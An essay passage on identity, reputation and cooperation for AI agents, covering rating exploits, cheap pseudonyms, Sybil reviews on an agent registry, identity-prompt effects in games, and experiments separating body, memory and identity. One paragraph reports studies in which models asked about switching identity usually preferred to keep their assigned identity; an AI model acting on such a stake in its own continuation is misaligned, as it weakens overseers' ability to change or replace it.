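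Knowing which agent is acting is different from knowing how well it will behave. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) uses a credential for an agent's identity and authority and a separate profile for its reliability. The main dispute is over reliability, specifically whether an agent's past behavior is a good predictor of its future behavior.

### The argument against rating agents

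Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argue that reputation can't work for language-model agents as it does for people. They list eight conditions that reputation has to meet if it is to encourage good behaviour, and three of them carry most of the argument:

- Past behaviour has to predict future behaviour.
- A bad reputation has to cost its holder something, and so change what the holder does.
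- A new identity has to be expensive.

An agent can fail all three. It consists of a language model, a prompt, tools and a memory, and its operator can replace any of these while keeping the name. The operator of a travel-booking agent with a thousand good ratings could switch it to a cheaper model and still display those ratings. Hu and colleagues call the name or address the container and everything behind it the configuration. Ratings attach to the container even though the configuration determines the behaviour.

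They describe three ways to exploit this gap. An operator can change an agent's configuration while keeping its good name, drop a bad name and start again under a new one, or copy a well-rated agent and run an altered version that people trust because it resembles the original.

They also argue that sanctions don't affect agents. A bad rating has no effect on a stateless model unless someone puts it into the model's prompt or memory, where an operator can delete it.

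The point about continuity is hard to answer, because a silent change of model can make an old rating worthless. The point about sanctions is weaker, because reciprocity doesn't require pain. Hu and colleagues say that exclusion must hurt, and cite research in which social exclusion activated a brain region involved in physical pain. But a fig tree that drops a badly pollinated fig removes the wasp's offspring whatever the wasp feels. In the population simulation by Tewolde and colleagues, models that earned less lost their users without learning anything. Ratings could work the same way if users abandoned badly rated agents and those agents did not return under new names.

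### Firms and accountable owners

Firms replace their staff, suppliers and even owners, yet keep reputations that customers find useful. Hu and colleagues reply that a firm's reputation ultimately rests on people with bodies: shareholders who lose money, executives who face prosecution and employees who lose their jobs.

This reply concedes that an agent with an owner can have a useful reputation, just as a firm can because the people behind it bear the losses. An owner who expects to earn money from a good name has a reason to test a new model before installing it. The rating then measures how well the owner looks after the agent, much as a restaurant's reputation can survive a change of cook.

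Hu and colleagues accept that this works for services with an identifiable operator. They expect it to become harder as agents delegate work to other agents, and to fail when nobody is responsible for an agent, for example when its owner has abandoned it or when it earns enough to pay for its own computing. They predict that the internet is heading in this direction. The commercial schemes are meant to counter this by tying each agent to a person.

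The law could also give software a lasting identity. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company, run by AI systems but owned by people. A public registry would list each company's owners and the cryptographic keys of its management, so a stranger could check an agent's credentials in a fraction of a second. Hu and colleagues object that this makes the owner accountable rather than the agent. That is true, but a customer mainly needs to know that bad conduct will have consequences for someone who could have prevented it.

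They themselves prefer to monitor agents while the agents act and to bind each identity to its configuration, so that any change to the model, prompt, tools or memory triggers a new evaluation and resets the reputation. They leave open how large a change must be to count. If every new memory counts, an agent that learns from each encounter will never build up a record, but excluding memories would let an operator use them to change the agent's behaviour without resetting its reputation.

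### Four properties that a body tends to supply together

Much of this disagreement comes from treating identity as one thing. A human body supplies at least four properties at once, and software can have any of them without the others:

- **Continuity:** the individual behind the identity keeps its memories and dispositions.
- **Uniqueness:** only one individual uses the identity, and only in one place at a time.
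- **Recognisability:** others can tell that they have met this individual before.
- **Cost of replacement:** a new identity is expensive or impossible to get.

| | Continuity | Uniqueness | Recognisability | Cost of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human body | Yes | Yes | Yes | Very high |
| Robot body | Hardware only | Yes for the body, no for its software | Usually | Price of a robot |
| Name | No | No | Weak, since others can use it | None |
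| Account | No | No, since several agents can share it | On one platform | Whatever the platform demands |
| Memory file | Partly | No, since anyone with access can copy it | No | None |
| Cryptographic key | No | No, since its holder can copy it | Strong | Almost none |

An agent can sign messages with the private half of a cryptographic key, and anyone can check the signature with the public half. A valid signature shows that the sender holds the same key as before, but it does not show that the same model is running or that only one agent has the key.

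The row for robots is a problem for the claim by Hu and colleagues that all eight of their conditions depend on having a body. An operator can install a new model in a robot overnight, and in the morning its partner will see the same machine at the same bench. Keeping the same body therefore doesn't guarantee that a robot keeps the same configuration. People are more predictable because nobody can replace their minds in this way.

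Some proposals tie an agent's identity to something physical, because keys alone are easy to copy and replace. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes anchoring agents' identities in hardware. A key that can't leave its chip is hard to copy, and replacing it means buying another chip. This would give an agent a physical component, but no way to sense or act. The company VeryAI ties agents to a scan of their owner's palm (Biometric Update, *VeryAI leverages palm biometrics to bind AI agents to users*). The scan identifies a unique owner, but one owner can still run thousands of agents.

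### Cheap pseudonyms

Long before language-model agents existed, Friedman and Resnick (2001) asked in their economics paper *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* how much cooperation can survive on the internet if people can change their names for free.

In their model, a large population meets in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma with T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1. After each round, a fraction α of the players leave for good and newcomers replace them, so a player stays for another round with probability w = 1 − α. Everyone can see the full history of every name. But a player can take a new name at any time, and nobody can tell that player from a real newcomer.

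If names were permanent, players could cooperate with everyone except those who had broken the rules in the previous round, and nobody would gain by defecting. When players can change names freely, a defector can escape this punishment by returning as a newcomer. The players could instead agree that a single defection by anyone ends all cooperation permanently. This would also remove the incentive to defect, but one accidental defection or one malicious player would end cooperation for everyone.

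In Friedman and Resnick's solution, newcomers cooperate with established players, who defect against them some of the time. A player who defects and then changes names has to go through this again. With w = 0.9, established players need to defect against newcomers about 58 per cent of the time. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no other equilibrium does appreciably better.

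The average payoff per round is then 1 − α/(2 − α), or about 0.95 at w = 0.9, compared with 1 under full cooperation. Most cooperation survives in Friedman and Resnick's result even when pseudonyms are free, and the loss falls on honest newcomers, whom others treat with suspicion. Hu and colleagues write that Friedman and Resnick proved that cooperation collapses in this case, which greatly overstates the result.

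The loss is small only if players stay for a while. Even without mistakes, w has to be above about 0.62 for the dues to work. Below that, an established player would gain by defecting and changing its name, even if all established players treated newcomers badly. An agent created for a single task and then deleted has a w well below that level.

### What a fresh name has to cost

Suppose people trust newcomers completely, as they might on a platform that wants to attract new users. A defector can then take a new name and immediately find another cooperative partner, so only the price of a new name can deter defection. Let that price be F, measured in the same points as the payoffs.

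An agent that defects once gains T − R immediately. With probability w there is another round, and the agent has to pay F before playing it. Defection does not pay if T − R ≤ wF, or

F ≥ (T − R)/w.

With the conventional payoffs and w = 0.8, this is 2/0.8, or 2.5 points. An honest agent can expect 3/0.2, or 15 points, from the whole game. An agent that defects in every round and pays F for a new name each time can expect (5 − 0.8F)/0.2, or 25 − 4F points. This is 25 points if names are free and 15 points, the same as the honest agent, if F = 2.5.

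Friedman and Resnick's dues come to the same amount. In a large population without mistakes, the smallest dues that work make a newcomer's first round worth (T − R)/w less than an established player's. Someone has to bear this loss, whether it comes as a fee or as bad treatment.

The calculation assumes that victims always trace a defection. If they trace it with probability q, the fee for a new name has to rise to (T − R)/(qw), because a defector who escapes notice can keep its old name. At w = 0.8, the fee is 5 points for q = 0.5 and 10 points for q = 0.25. Raising it above 10 points has no effect, because the defector would rather keep its bad name and accept permanent punishment, losing 2 points a round for an expected five rounds. When q is below 0.25, no fee is high enough to deter defection.

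Fees also affect rich and poor differently. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, a wealthy player minds a fee only a hundredth as much as a poor one. At w = 0.9, a fee that deters the wealthy player would amount to about 111 points for the poor player, while a lifetime of full cooperation is worth only 10. A fee that deters a large company from cheating with its agents might shut out a hobbyist.

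A good reputation can increase the temptation to cheat. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model an agent whose reputation brings it more business. As its record improves, it has more to lose by cheating but also handles more money that it could steal. A fee that protects small jobs may therefore fail to protect large ones. Gatta and colleagues consider a deposit that grows with the value of the agent's work and that the agent loses if it cheats. However, deposits also make honest work more expensive.

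Friedman and Resnick's preferred remedy is a free pseudonym that its holder cannot replace. An intermediary checks each person's real identity and issues them one pseudonym per community. A cryptographic method keeps the intermediary from learning which pseudonym belongs to whom, so people could build a reputation and keep their privacy. For software, the intermediary would have to decide what counts as one agent. Issuing one pseudonym to each owner would be easier, but the reputation would then again belong to the owner.

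### A registry where names and praise are cheap

ERC-8004, a standard for recording agents' identities and ratings on blockchains (shared public ledgers), already shows what can happen without such safeguards. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined its use on three blockchains from its launch in January 2026 to mid-May. People had registered more than 170,000 agents, but only 3 to 15 per cent, depending on the blockchain, had both a valid description and a working address for contacting them.

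The ratings were no more reliable. Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59 and 91 per cent of reviewers as likely part of a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. Removing these reviewers' ratings left between 16 and 87 per cent of rated agents with no valid ratings. The median cost of creating or destroying a reputation was about five cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains.

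At these prices, a newcomer can pay to look like an established agent, and the dues that Friedman and Resnick rely on no longer protect anyone. Each identity is also a token that its owner can transfer, so a buyer could acquire a good record along with the name. But anyone can register on ERC-8004 without proving who they are, so its problems are a reason to verify owners, as the Know Your Agent schemes propose, not evidence that verification would fail.

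### Changing only what a model is told

Changing only how an agent's identity is described can also affect cooperation. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had two language models play twenty rounds of a public goods game, in which each could put up to 10 points per round into a pot that grew by 60 per cent. The prompt described the other player either as "another AI agent" or as the model itself.

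In the first two studies, the second description was false, because GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. The prompts also instructed some models to put the common good first and others to put their own payoff first. The table shows how many more points per round each model contributed when it was told it was playing itself.

| Model | Study 1, both for the common good | Study 1, both selfish | Study 2, both for the common good | Study 2, both selfish |
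|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

In the first study, a name changed average contributions over the game by up to about 4 points out of 10. Selfish pairs gave more with a name, while public-spirited pairs gave less. Long and Teplica say at one point that both kinds of pair contributed less, but their figures contradict this for the selfish pairs.

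The second study used reworded prompts, stopped reminding the models who they were playing against and did not ask for reasoning. The largest average difference fell to 1.3 points, and some differences changed direction. Part of the original effect may therefore have come from the reminders, which Claude sometimes treated as a hint to reconsider its strategy.

A third study used real copies, with four instances of one model in each game. When prompted to put the common good first, Claude and Llama this time gave more if they were told they were playing themselves, by up to 2.5 and 1.5 points per round respectively. GPT-4o showed no significant difference. Calling one group's partner "your workshop robot" and the other's "another AI agent" therefore introduces a confound whose direction is hard to predict.

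Models also differ in how they respond to an assigned identity. *The Artificial Self* prompted each model with an identity, such as its trained weights, a single conversation or a character, and then asked it to rate switching to another. Models given a coherent identity usually preferred to keep it. A follow-up, *incoherent ai identities can also be stable*, found that models can prefer to keep even a self-contradictory identity, though this preference was weaker in more capable models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

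These are stated preferences, and the models had no partner to cooperate with or exploit. But Hu and colleagues cite work by Douglas and colleagues in which changing a model's idea of what it was affected its behaviour as much as changing its goals did. It would be worth testing whether a model that identifies with its weights treats a copy as itself, and whether one that identifies with a single conversation treats the copy as a stranger.

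### Persistence in deployed agents

Agents in use in late 2026 can have a memory store, saved documents and an account that lasts for months, so it would be wrong to treat them as bare, stateless models. An agent that works inside a customer's bank account has access to a persistent identity, although that identity belongs to the customer. Agents registered under ERC-8004 have lasting public identifiers, even if many of those agents do nothing.

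Storing information does not guarantee that an agent will behave consistently over time. In *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, Perrier and Bennett (2026) distinguish information an agent has stored from information active when it makes a decision. A stored privacy rule can affect a choice only if the program retrieves it in time.

They also show that an agent can pass a test of each part of its identity and still never act on all the parts together. Suppose that a program loads an agent's role on even-numbered steps and its safety rule on odd-numbered ones. Each is loaded at some point in any two consecutive steps, so the agent can answer questions about either. But the two are never loaded at the same time, so the agent will fail any task that requires both. An agent could likewise store a partner's name and that partner's record of defections but never load them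 together, which would leave it unable to reciprocate even though it had stored all the information it needed.

An experimenter therefore can't infer what past information an agent can use from its type of model or the size of its memory store. Text agents might carry information between supposedly independent games through saved notes, while robots with large archives might fail to retrieve the relevant entry. The experimenter could detect both problems by logging exactly what each agent's model receives before every move.

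## An experiment that varies the body separately from memory, identity and repetition

If memory explains why some robots cooperate more than text agents, whether it is a confound depends on why the robots have it. Memory is a confound if a designer happened to give a memory file only to the robots. But if the robots remember each other because each is a single machine that stays in the workshop and keeps its logs on its own disk, memory is a mediator, a step in the body's effect, and removing it also removes part of that effect.

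Whether to remove it depends on what the experimenter wants to know. The total effect of a body is the change in cooperation when an agent gets a body along with everything that having one brings about. This matters to someone deciding whether to build robots or text agents. The controlled direct effect is the change when an agent gets a body while the experimenter holds its persistence (here meaning memory, identity and repetition together) at a chosen level. This matters to someone who could give a text agent the same persistence and wants to know whether a body would add anything. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines it as

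CDE(m) = E{Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)}.

Here Y is the outcome, such as the rate of cooperation; 1 and 0 stand for having and not having a body; m is the level of persistence; and E is the average over all agents. According to *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013), a variable has a direct effect if changing it changes the outcome for at least one setting of the other variables. Finding no effect of a body in one-time games therefore doesn't rule out a direct effect in longer ones.

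### Filling in the missing cells

Suppose that embodied agents with persistence cooperate 70 per cent of the time and bodiless agents that meet only once cooperate 20 per cent of the time. The figures are invented, but the comparison is like one between two robots in a workshop and two model calls. Testing embodied agents that meet only once and bodiless agents with persistence would show where the 50-point gap comes from.

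| First example | Persistent | One-time | Effect of persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Body** | 70% | 25% | 45 points |
| **No body** | 65% | 20% | 45 points |
| **Effect of the body** | 5 points | 5 points | |

The direct effect of the body is 5 points at either level of persistence. The total effect also depends on how much more common persistence is among robots than among text agents. If every robot has it and no text agent does, the total effect is 5 + 45, or 50 points. If 90 per cent of robots and 10 per cent of text agents have it, the total effect is 5 + 0.8 × 45, or 41 points. If developers then give persistence to 80 per cent of text agents, the total effect falls to 5 + 0.1 × 45, or 9.5 points, although the robots have not changed.

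A body can also reduce cooperation while the usual comparison makes it look helpful.

| Second example | Persistent | One-time | Effect of persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Body** | 55% | 10% | 45 points |
| **No body** | 65% | 20% | 45 points |
| **Effect of the body** | −10 points | −10 points | |

The body lowers cooperation by 10 points for both persistent and one-time agents, perhaps because partners mistake the robots' accidents for defection. A researcher who compared only bodiless one-time agents with embodied persistent agents would miss this, because cooperation rises from 20 to 55 per cent between those two groups.

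In practice, the body's effect may depend on whether agents persist. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (2019) points out that the controlled direct effect can vary with the level at which the mediator is held, and from one individual to another. If the missing cells in the first example were 20 per cent for embodied one-time agents and 55 per cent for bodiless persistent ones, the body would add 15 points in lasting relationships and nothing in single meetings, and the average of 7.5 points would describe neither case. Something like this is quite plausible because the effect of memory is unstable in language models, so an experimenter should report the effect of the body separately at each level.

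### Changing one property at a time

Persistence in these tables combines memory, identity and repetition. Testing every combination of the three, with and without a body, takes 16 groups. A smaller design needs only 10 groups because it tests five versions, each with and without a body. One version has all three properties, three versions each lack a different one, and the last has none.

| Property | Agents with bodies | Agents without bodies |
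|---|---|---|
| Memory | Erase or restore the record of the partner's moves | Erase or restore the same record in the prompt |
| Identity | Identical shells, with positions shuffled out of sight | One shared label, with messages in shuffled places |
| Repetition | Announce w and draw the match length at random | Announce the same w and use the same lengths |

The same language model, with the same instructions, should choose the moves in every group. The experimenter should also record the agent's choices separately from its partner's, because a body might change how an agent behaves, how others treat it, or both.

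Identical shells do not hide a robot's identity if each robot always works at the same bench, or if partners can watch the robots change places. An experiment that is not about recognition should use several different bodies, so that its results don't depend on one apparent race or gender, as they might with the single avatar Hale and colleagues used.

Swapping two robots' bodies would show what a partner uses to recognize them. Suppose robot A has always cooperated with a partner and robot B has always defected. The experimenter exchanges the robots' programs and memories without telling the partner. If the partner still trusts body A, the partner has been identifying the robot by its body. The experimenter can exchange the labels of two text agents in the same way. If partners follow the labels as closely as they follow the bodies, bodies don't help recognition in any way that labels can't.

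The experimenter should tell agents in the one-time groups that w is zero. For the other groups, the experimenter can draw the match lengths in advance, so that the first match with robots lasts exactly as long as the first match with text agents.

Equal information is harder to arrange, because the experimenter must either describe to the text agent whatever the robot's camera shows or withhold it from the robot's program. Both agents must also have the same opportunities to talk. Anwar and Georgalos found that people cooperated with a chatbot 49 per cent of the time without communication and 84 per cent when they could chat once before the first round. Chatting before every round added less than one percentage point. If a robot greets its partner and a text agent only submits moves, the greeting could produce a large difference in cooperation unrelated to the body.

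Participants in every group should also be told the same thing about memory, because evidence cited in *The Emotional Dilemma* suggests that announcing a memory erasure can itself change how people play.

### What a transferred memory carries with it

Moving a memory from one agent to another may not cleanly separate memory from the body, because the memory may carry more than facts about a partner. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, ran a social network of fifty language-model agents, each with a fixed persona in its prompt and a memory that it wrote for itself. In another run, they added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. They then gave twenty ordinary agents either that agent's persona or its memory, and tested them on personality questionnaires.

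Changing either the persona or the memory moved an ordinary agent about 60 per cent of the way towards the authoritarian one, and memory had the slightly larger effect. The two shares add up to more than 100 per cent, perhaps because the persona influences what an agent writes down, so the two effects overlap, or because distances in different directions don't add up like lengths along a line.

Memory also affected what the agents did. By the end of its run, the authoritarian agent had stopped acting. When Alisch and colleagues restarted an ordinary agent with the authoritarian agent's memory and conversation history, the ordinary agent also took no action for the next 24 hours, even though it kept its own persona.

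All twenty pairs involved the same authoritarian agent and the same model, so other transfers may have weaker effects. Still, an experimenter who copies a robot's whole memory into a text agent might be copying its habits as well. Transferring only a list of the partner's past moves would be safer. The experimenter could also transfer whole memories between two robots and between two text agents, to measure the effect of a transfer when the type of body stays the same.

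### Two identities in one robot

The number of identities need not match the number of bodies, though it usually does. In *Meet My Sidekick!*, Moore, Zhang and colleagues (2026) presented one robot to some people as a single agent and to others as two. The robot was a Stretch 3, which has a camera for a head and an arm with a gripper. In one version, an agent called Ping controlled the head and base and spoke from the head, while another called Pong controlled the arm and spoke from a speaker on the wrist. In another version, Ping and Pong shared the whole robot, both spoke from the head, and said "we" instead of "I". A third group met only Ping.

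The analysis covered 36 people, twelve per version. Afterwards, they marked where they thought each agent was. With divided control, nine of the twelve placed Ping in the head and Pong in the gripper. Even in the version where the agents supposedly shared the whole body, seven of twelve did the same, perhaps because Pong did the talking about the arm's actions.

People also divided the blame. In one task the robot sorted blocks beside the participant, and the researchers planned for it to fail to grasp one block and drop another. The table shows how many people blamed each agent.

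| Version of the robot | Mostly blamed | People, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | Ping | 12 |
| Two agents with divided control | Pong alone | 8 |
| Two agents sharing the body | Both | 8 |

The difference between the two versions with two agents was significant (p = 0.04). In a second task, the robot swept everyone's blocks off the table. The pattern was similar, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.29), possibly because this accident involved the base as well as the arm, and Ping controlled the base.

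People saw one or two possible culprits for the same mistake by the same machine, depending on how it introduced itself and where its voices came from. In the earlier notation, this affects q, the chance of tracing a defection to the agent responsible. Identity was not fully separated from the body, since people also used parts of the body to tell the agents apart. Some also confused the two names. Moore and colleagues did not include a cooperation game, and clumsiness is different from selfishness, so we don't yet know whether people would punish Pong and go on cooperating with Ping.

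### One identity in three bodies

Tejwani, Moreno and colleagues (2020), in *Migratable AI*, did the reverse and moved one identity between bodies. Each of 72 people talked to an Alexa speaker about an upcoming job interview, then to a mobile robot at a reception desk, and then to a smart television in a waiting room. For half of the people, all three devices had the same voice and a similar panda-like face. Independently of this, for half of the people, each device had access to what they had told the previous ones, such as their name and how they felt about the interview. All four groups had the same number of conversational turns.

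Participants then played a game once with each device. A player had four tokens, each worth one dollar if kept and two dollars to the other player if given away. If both players gave everything, each earned eight dollars, and if both kept everything, each earned four. A player who kept everything and received everything earned twelve. Tejwani and colleagues added the tokens a person gave to the tokens they expected to receive, and scaled the sum to a score from 0 to 1. Information that travelled with the agent raised the average score from 0.33 to 0.50. A constant identity raised it from 0.37 to 0.46, which was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.065).

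The most interesting result is in the four groups' individual scores, which these averages don't show. The paper gives those scores only in a graph, but the averages and the order of the significance tests determine each one to within about 0.02.

| | Same identity | Different identities |
|---|---|---|
| **Information carried over** | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| **Information not carried over** | 0.31 | 0.35 |

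A constant identity raised the score by about 0.22, but only when the agent also remembered the person. Memory made little difference unless the agent seemed to be the same one. Several comments fit this. Two people said they lost trust because what they told one device had been shared with a seemingly different one. Another, whose agent looked the same but had forgotten everything, said it didn't feel like their own agent. An experimenter who changed only memory or only identity could have concluded that neither matters much.

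The score combines generosity with expectations, so it does not measure cooperation alone. Every participant met the same three bodies, no group played with a bodiless agent, and nobody played a second round with the same device.

No experiment yet seems to cross having a body with persistence in a repeated social dilemma, at least among computer-science preprints. Hale and colleagues crossed a simulated body with the agent's tone, professional or hostile. *Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity in Child-Robot Interactions* varied a robot's record but not its body. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) only proposes experiments that vary identity and memory in embodied agents. Its suggestion to test people again after a delay is worth adopting here, because an agent that seems like a stranger just after a change may later seem familiar again.

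### How many matches the experiment needs

Suppose an experimenter wants to detect the difference between 65 and 70 per cent, the persistent column of the first example. The usual standards are a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. If each match supplies one yes-or-no result, such as whether the agent cooperated in a round chosen at random, the number of independent matches in each cell has to be about

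n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

With p₁ = 0.65 and p₂ = 0.70, detecting the effect of the body takes 7.84 × 0.4375/0.0025, or about 1,370, matches per cell. Detecting the effect of persistence in the same example, where the rates are 20 and 65 per cent, takes about 15. A small pilot study would therefore easily detect the effect of persistence but almost certainly miss the effect of the body.

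An experimenter who assumes that the body has the same effect in both columns can combine them and needs only about 615 matches per cell. Testing that assumption takes about 2,460 matches per cell, or nearly 10,000 in all, if the experiment is to detect a 5-point difference between the body's effects in the two columns. *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* advises researchers to decide in advance which of these aims they have, since one trial can seldom serve both well.

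These numbers refer to matches rather than rounds, because rounds within a match are not independent. For example, one accidental defection can start a feud that causes a dozen more. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of observations in a cluster (here, rounds in a match). The ICC (intracluster correlation) is 0 if observations in a cluster are no more alike than observations from different clusters, and 1 if they are identical.

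*Randomized community trial on nosocomial infection control educational module for nurses*, a study in Yemen, assumed 16 nurses per hospital and an intraclass correlation (ICC) of only 0.05, which gave a design effect of 1.75 and raised the required number of nurses in each group from 93 to 163. Rounds in a match are likely to be far more alike than nurses in a hospital. If each match has ten rounds and the ICC is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so ten rounds provide about as much information as 1.8 independent ones. The experimenter would then need about 755 matches per cell, rather than the 137 needed if every round were independent.

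The same problem arises across matches. If one person plays twenty matches, that person's habits affect all of them. If one robot with a squeaky arm plays every embodied match, no number of matches can separate the effect of having a body from the effect of the arm. The experiment therefore needs several robots, and language-model agents need several prompts and models. When agents mix freely, even separate pairs influence each other, so it is safest to treat each whole society as one observation. For this reason, Alisch and colleagues ran their society ten times from the same starting point.

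### Whether persistence is part of having a body

Some researchers would object that this design removes essential parts of embodiment before measuring its effects. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, define embodiment by two conditions. The first is that the agent is part of its environment, so events can damage its sensors, limbs or decision-making process. The second is that the agent drifts towards a state from which it can't recover unless it keeps acting to prevent this. On this view, a robot that an experimenter restores to its original condition after every game is barely embodied, so the agents in the cell for embodied one-time agents aren't properly embodied.

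The objection changes what the results are called more than what the experimenter should do. If continuity is part of embodiment by definition, all 50 points in the first example are an effect of embodiment. But someone choosing between buying robots and giving text agents a memory would still want to know that memory, identity and repetition accounted for 45 of those points.

The definition also doesn't separate robots from software as cleanly as it must for the objection to hold. Christov-Moore and colleagues treat embodiment as a matter of degree and grant that even ordinary simulated learners have some. A text agent also faces an irreversible end if its operator permanently deletes it when its budget runs out. Conversely, Kuehn, La Delfa and colleagues (2025), in *Humans Co-exist, So Must Embodied Artificial Agents*, argue that current robots have bodies but no lasting, reciprocal relationship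 with the people around them, because most of their learning stops before deployment.

Christov-Moore and colleagues' argument about care also relies on persistence. They reason that a vulnerable agent that plans far ahead depends on others who can help it, and so gains by protecting them. This incentive is close to the shadow of the future, and it exists only if the others will still be there to help. Varying vulnerability while holding persistence constant would test whether vulnerability has any effect beyond that of expected future interaction.

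Experimenters can vary whether damage persists separately from memory, at least in simulation. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (Chen and Chen, 2026) describes a model in which an agent with a simulated body answers or refuses requests and can ask its partners to protect it from damage. Some partners respond better to an appeal for help and others to an offer of exchange, and the agent learns which to use from how each partner phrases requests. After 60 encounters, Chen and Chen continued each agent's life in three ways. In the first, damage built up until the agent died. In the second, the program undid any damage before the next encounter, and in the third, the agent suffered no damage. The agent kept its memory in all three.

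Without lasting damage, the agents kept adapting their words to their partners, so this social skill did not require mortality once learned. Their choices depended slightly more on their health when damage lasted, by about 0.016 on a scale from 0 (identical choices) to 1 (completely different choices). This small effect is hard to interpret because the agents without lasting damage also pursued an external score instead of a longer life. The experiment has no social dilemma because the partners followed fixed rules, but it shows how to build the missing comparison.

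Vulnerability doesn't automatically make an agent care about others, either. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, simulated two agents whose energy runs down, only one of which could reach food. At each step it could eat or pass food to its partner. It learned to reduce its drive, D, a measure of how far its energy was from the desired level. It rarely passed any food, even when it could see that its partner's energy was low. It began to share when Yoshida and Man added half of the partner's drive to its own:

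D = D(own) + 0.5 × D(partner).

Christov-Moore and colleagues cite this result and accept that care appeared only with the added term. But it is not a decisive test of their view, because the agent had little self-interested reason to keep its partner alive. The simulation ended if either agent went without food for too long, but the reward included no separate penalty for this. Christov-Moore and colleagues' far-sighted agents would have more reason to keep a partner alive.

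A better test would give robots and text agents the same memory, identities and continuation probability, and then make losses either reversible or permanent for both. In the permanent condition, each failed exchange might reduce a robot's battery capacity and a text agent's computing budget by the same proportion. If permanent losses raised cooperation equally in both groups, vulnerability would affect cooperation without requiring a physical body.
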